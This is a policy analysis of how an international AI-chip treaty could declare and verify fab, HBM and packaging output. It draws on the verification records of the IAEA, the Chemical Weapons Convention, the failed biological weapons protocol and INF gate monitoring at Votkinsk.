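If HBM limits how many AI chips a state can finish, the parties could declare HBM and packaging output and leave phone fabs out of the declarations. This would add little reporting work, because AI chips already use nearly all HBM and a phone company would have nothing to report. HBM declarations could also give an early signal, because HBM wafers have to start about as early as the wafers for the processors they will be packaged with. If China declared an output of 2 million stacks a year, the other parties would know it couldn't build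 more than about 250,000 910Cs from new Chinese HBM, however many wafers SMIC switched to AI chips.

Stockpiles weaken that calculation. SemiAnalysis estimates that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the announcement of American controls and their enforcement. A declaration of new production would not include these stockpiles. The parties would also need an inventory of the stacks that existed when the treaty began, and a state could understate how many it held.

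Memory makers can switch production too. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would release 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory. The same wafers could make about 9 billion gigabits of HBM, roughly a quarter of the world's demand in 2026. Memory makers would first need equipment to drill connections through the dies and stack them. In 2025 China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had not installed enough of this equipment to convert its standard lines, though SemiAnalysis thought the conversion was inevitable. A declaration limited to HBM output would not cover those lines until they were converted.

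Packaging is spread over several companies. Besides TSMC, Chiam and colleagues name ASE and Amkor, which package chips on contract, and Intel, whose own packaging method Google and Amazon have begun to use for their AI chips. Epoch AI describes packaging as a strength of Chinese industry and names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. A list of packaging plants would have to cover all of these companies, many of which also package ordinary chips.

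The Ascend 950PR poses the biggest problem because it doesn't use HBM. It makes up half of the units that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 and about 43% of their computing power. If SMIC moved a quarter of its 60,000 advanced wafers a month to this chip, it would make 375,000 more chips a month. That is about 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, more than two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole output in 2026. This assumes 25 finished chips per wafer, with about 35% of the 400 mm² dies working, as the 70% yield on a phone die would imply. The chips' memory would take about 1% of the world's DRAM. The 950PR reads its memory at less than half the speed of an H100, which makes it poor for some work, but its arithmetic would still count towards a training run.

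An HBM declaration would not reveal this switch, and a packaging declaration would reveal it only if it covered the plants that join the 950PR's dies. If SMIC's 7 nm capacity were declared, the other parties would at least know how many wafers could be switched to AI chips. Memory and packaging declarations are therefore a good substitute for declaring older logic fabs, whose chips would be slow in any case, but a poor one for declaring the few fabs at 7 nm and below.

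## What existing treaties declare: output, capacity or both

Arms control negotiators have had to decide whether to require declarations of what a plant makes or what it could make. For nuclear material, chemicals, germs and missiles, they seldom chose only one.

### Nuclear material and the Iraqi programme

International inspectors at first covered only single items such as research reactors. Baker describes how they later came to cover every nuclear facility in a state. Under the standard agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1972, a state that possesses nuclear material declares it and describes each facility that holds any, including the facility's nominal capacity. The IAEA therefore learns a plant's capacity only once the plant holds nuclear material.

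The operator's main document is an inventory that lists the type, quantity, form and location of all the material at a site, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The IAEA combines these inventories into a balance and compares it with what inspectors measure. The accounts of wafers and dies described earlier would work the same way.

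Iraq had accepted these rules, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year in the 1980s. They checked the reactor fuel and found none missing. Iraqi engineers were working on enriching uranium with large magnets and centrifuges in other buildings on the same site and at plants elsewhere. The inspectors went only to agreed points in declared buildings. In theory the IAEA could ask for a special inspection of other places, but it had never used that power to look for a secret plant. The programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991. Baker concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that this failure drove governments to strengthen them.

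The old rules also required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. In 1992 the IAEA began asking for the design as soon as a state decided to build, but Iran was still under the earlier rule when an exile group revealed a large enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the plant. If output triggered chip declarations, a state could make the same argument about a fab until the fab produced its first AI chips.

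The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, and about 140 states have brought it into force. It extends declarations to factories that never handle nuclear material. One annex lists 15 kinds of manufacturing, starting with centrifuge rotor tubes and the assembly of centrifuges, and the state must describe the "scale of operations" at each location. The state must also describe every building on a nuclear site, which at Tuwaitha would have included the ones that inspectors never entered. The IAEA can usually demand access with 24 hours' notice.

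Baker found no known major failure under this stronger system, though it has faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat. The earlier system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

For uranium mines, the Additional Protocol resembles the two-layer scheme for fabs, with the layers reversed. The state declares each mine's capacity but reports actual production only as a national total. The IAEA can ask for an individual mine's production.

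Even so, the manufacturing list depends on what a plant makes, not on what it could make. A workshop that makes centrifuge tubes has to declare itself, but one that makes aircraft parts on the same machines does not. The list just applies the trigger one step further up the supply chain. The equivalent for chips would be a rule that covers any fab making logic at 16/14 nm or below, whoever buys it. That rule would put a much larger burden on honest companies, because centrifuge tubes have few civilian uses, while advanced logic goes into ordinary phones.

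Chips are easier to account for than uranium. A plant that processes uranium as powder or gas always loses some in its pipes and filters, so its records never exactly match the uranium it has, whereas an inspector can count dies one by one. But enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can identify them long after the operator has cleaned the room. A fab that has switched from AI chips to phone chips has no such residue, so inspectors would depend on records and on any wafers still there.

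Krawec suggests a similar inventory for data centers, covering their chips, memory and networking hardware. She rates it as hard to achieve for now because no international body has the authority to demand one. A treaty on fabs would also need to create such a body.

### Ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extended declarations to private industry on a large scale. Earlier arms control had seldom covered factories, according to a 1993 report for the US Congress reproduced by The Black Vault.

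The convention mostly uses output triggers. A site must declare when its yearly quantity passes a threshold, which ranges from 1 kilogram for the most dangerous chemical with some civilian use, through 30 tonnes for toxic chemicals that industry makes in bulk, to 200 tonnes for ordinary organic chemicals. Two other rules keep sites from moving on and off the list. For the more dangerous group, known as Schedule 2, a site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next one, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists. If the operator changes its plans during the year, the state must report the new activity at least five days before it starts. A treaty could apply the same rules to a fab whose orders for AI chips come and go.

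Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only Schedule 2 plants have to report their capacity. The convention's text, published by its inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines production capacity as the "annual quantitative potential for manufacturing a specific chemical". This is based on the process the plant uses or, if it isn't running yet, plans to use. The figure is the maximum output shown in test runs or, if there are none, the output calculated from the design.

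This definition would be ambiguous for a fab. A line making phone chips has a large capacity for AI processors if "process" means TSMC's 4 nm technology, but none if it means the set of masks and recipes for one product. A chip treaty could avoid this ambiguity by measuring capacity in wafer starts on each process technology, without reference to a particular chip.

The convention considers a plant's ability to convert once the plant is already on the list. The declaration for a Schedule 2 plant states whether it is dedicated to the declared chemical or multi-purpose. On the first visit, inspectors assess the site's "capability and convertibility" for making toxic chemicals, which helps determine how often they return.

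Ordinary chemical plants make none of the chemicals that the convention names. OPCW (2012) explained that inspectors visit them because their complex equipment could be converted to make chemical weapons. It counted them as about 85% of the nearly 5,000 sites open to inspection. The UK government (2016) likewise told companies that "versatile production capabilities" made such sites relevant. But the legal trigger is still the tonnes of ordinary chemicals produced in the past year, which a company can read from its books, so nobody has to predict what the plant could make.

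The Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration for ordinary chemical plants is the best precedent for declaring a fab that makes phone chips. As under the convention, an ordinary fact would trigger the declaration, such as the sale of 7 nm chips, and the form could be short. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, ordinary plant sites declare their name, address, main activities, approximate number of plants, and production in broad ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but not their capacity. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

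Under the convention, the OPCW gives member states, on request, the names, addresses and main activities of Schedule 2 sites, but generally not their capacity or the quantities they make. A similar rule for chips would still disclose fab addresses, so China's fear about a fab list would remain.

In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the talks listed inspections of ordinary plants among the few issues on which consensus had "remained elusive" and proposed a compromise. The final rules are weak. Each year, a state receives at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites it declares under the two least dangerous categories, capped at 20. Inspectors give five days' notice and stay for 24 hours. A country with 20 fabs would get at most four inspections a year, far too few for the monthly sampling that would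 catch small diversions.

Because wafer processing is slow, the five days' notice would be less of a problem at a fab, but the limit on visits would still matter. The OPCW also has to choose among thousands of sites, and OPCW (2023) found that a plant's relevance score had no significant effect on its chance of selection within a given pool. An inspectorate for the 48 or so advanced fabs would not need to pick sites at random.

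Syria made the worst known false declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it concerned weapons rather than industry. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors doubted for years that the list was complete. In May 2026, after a change of government, an OPCW team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

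The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that states have not used such rights when a great power backs the suspect. They prefer that anomalies in monitoring data trigger inspections automatically. The problem would be worse in a chip treaty, where the suspect might itself be a great power.

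A laboratory can match a sample to a list of named chemicals because each chemical has a fixed identity. Chip makers can design a chip to fall just below a performance threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20, which is about 1% under the US limit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules have largely held since 1997 because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

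### Biological plants and the protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In Geneva from 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol to add declarations and visits. Before then, the Soviet Union had built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and kept it in reserve behind a civilian front. By later estimates, the plant could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within ten months of an order. A declaration covering only the germs produced would have missed most of that capacity.

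Some of the proposed triggers for declaration depended on what a site did, such as working with pathogens on an agreed list, making vaccines or taking part in a biodefence programme. Others depended on its equipment, such as a laboratory with the highest level of containment or fermenters above a certain volume, whatever it grew in them. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, combined both kinds in a complete draft in March 2001.

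A state could evade the activity triggers by using a pathogen that wasn't on the list or by leaving its plant idle. Equipment triggers risked covering makers of antibiotics, enzymes and food, which also use fermenters. Raising the volume threshold would exempt most of them, but a small fermenter can grow enough of a pathogen to be dangerous, and a new batch takes only days.

The American drug industry objected mainly to the visits. Its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, accepted investigations of a specific suspicion but opposed routine or random visits. Companies feared losing production strains, since a few cells are enough to regrow a microbe that took years to develop. They also worried that a false accusation would damage their reputation. The US government also wanted to limit how many of its biodefence sites it would have to declare.

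On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The United States argued that the draft would not detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The group broke up in August without agreeing on a final report. At a review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the delegates suspended the meeting for a year and never returned to the protocol.

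The American argument had some merit, because the list would have been long and still incomplete. Fabs would be much easier to list, because a brewery can't be converted into one. Chipmakers are more like drug companies when it comes to trade secrets, because they have as much reason to keep outsiders away from their production lines.

Industry's attitude made a large difference. American chemical companies helped to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention, held trial inspections and supported its ratification, while drug companies lobbied to restrict the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. So few companies own advanced fabs that opposition from TSMC, Samsung and Intel alone could badly weaken a treaty.

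### The gate at Votkinsk

The closest match to a fab that makes both phone and AI chips is the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had physically similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars.

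The treaty used one trigger for declarations and another for monitoring. Each side declared the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of its banned missiles and updated the figures every six months, according to NTI. Neither side had to declare how many missiles a factory could build. Inspectors could monitor the gates of a plant that made a permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to" a banned one, so the Soviet Union had to accept them at Votkinsk. The right to monitor lapsed if, after the first two years, production of such missiles stopped for 12 months in a row, and returned if production resumed.

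Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant. For up to 13 years they could watch its exits day and night and patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they could not go inside. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), they used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured passing vehicles, and a computer calculated whether each vehicle was big enough to hold a banned item. Inspectors could weigh, measure and X-ray the large railcars. The X-ray had to show whether a missile's second stage was 2.87 metres long, as on an SS-20, or 3.07 metres long, as on an SS-25. Eight times a year the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside.

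Soviet inspectors had the same right at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The inspectors used a measuring tape on those large enough to hold a missile stage and let the rest go.

The comparison with chips holds well up to this point. A phone fab's owner would also strongly prefer inspectors outside the plant, and the gate test looks practical for wafers. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month sends out about 28 an hour, few enough for an automatic camera at a single exit to photograph each one and measure its dies. Large AI processors would stand out from phone chips, as a long missile stage did from a short one. For this to work, the operator would have to open every box in clean air and send out all wafers uncut.

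The method fails once the wafers are cut into dies. The 250,000 AI processors that the mixed fab makes in a month weigh about 350 kilograms as bare dies and would fit in a small van. Eight openings a year were a useful backup to X-raying every large railcar because missiles were few and each one mattered. The phone fab, however, fills about 9,600 wafer boxes a year. If four boxes a month held AI wafers, eight random openings would have about a 4% chance of finding one. A chip designer can also split one large die into several small ones, whereas the Soviet Union could not easily redesign the SS-20 to look like another missile.

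The X-ray system was not in use for the first 21 months because Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and procedures. When the plant announced a railcar carrying a missile on March 1, 1990, the Americans asked to scan it and the Soviet side refused. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the railcar stood under guard until March 9, when the plant moved it out without a scan. Two more followed the same day. The Americans had the first canister opened and measured the other two railcars by hand, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries settled the dispute in five days at the plant, and the scanner was running by the end of the month. A treaty on fabs should therefore settle the inspection equipment before it takes effect, since a 21-month delay would be long enough to convert a production line from phone chips to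 AI chips and ship the AI chips for a year.

The treaty later collapsed over a different weapon. The United States accused Russia of violating it with a ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied, and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts. The monitors at Votkinsk could not have prevented this, because their rights under the treaty had expired in 2001 and Russia built the cruise missile elsewhere. Monitoring the gate of one plant covers only that plant, so it cannot replace a complete list of plants.

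The nationality of the inspectors also matters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspect each other directly under 95% of the bilateral arrangements in their database, as they did at Votkinsk. Multilateral treaties use an institution's staff about 47% of the time, roughly ten times as often as bilateral ones. If Washington and Beijing followed the usual bilateral pattern, American officials would monitor the gates of SMIC's fabs, the outcome China has most reason to resist.

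### Two fabs under the old rules

The phone fab and the mixed fab from the earlier example would face quite different duties if negotiators copied each of the rules that entered into force:

| Rule to copy | Phone fab | Mixed fab |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inventories | Nothing | All AI chips on site, and the fab's capacity |
| Additional Protocol's manufacturing list, extended to advanced logic | Location and scale of production | Location and scale of production |
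| Schedule 2 chemicals | Nothing until it expects to make AI chips | AI chips made, capacity for each model, and whether the fab also makes other products |
| Ordinary chemical plants, with advanced logic as the trigger | Location and a broad range for its output | Location and a broad range for its output |
| INF gate monitoring | Inspectors at the gate, with no capacity figure | Inspectors at the gate, with no capacity figure |

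The rows differ in how much a state could hide by keeping a fab on phone chips until it was ready to leave the treaty. Under the nuclear inventory, it could hide the whole fab, as Iraq hid its enrichment plants. Under the Schedule 2 rule, it would have to give notice before making its first AI wafer, but the other parties would have to trust it to do so. Only under the remaining three would the other parties know about the phone fab beforehand, and they still would not learn how many wafers it could switch to AI chips.
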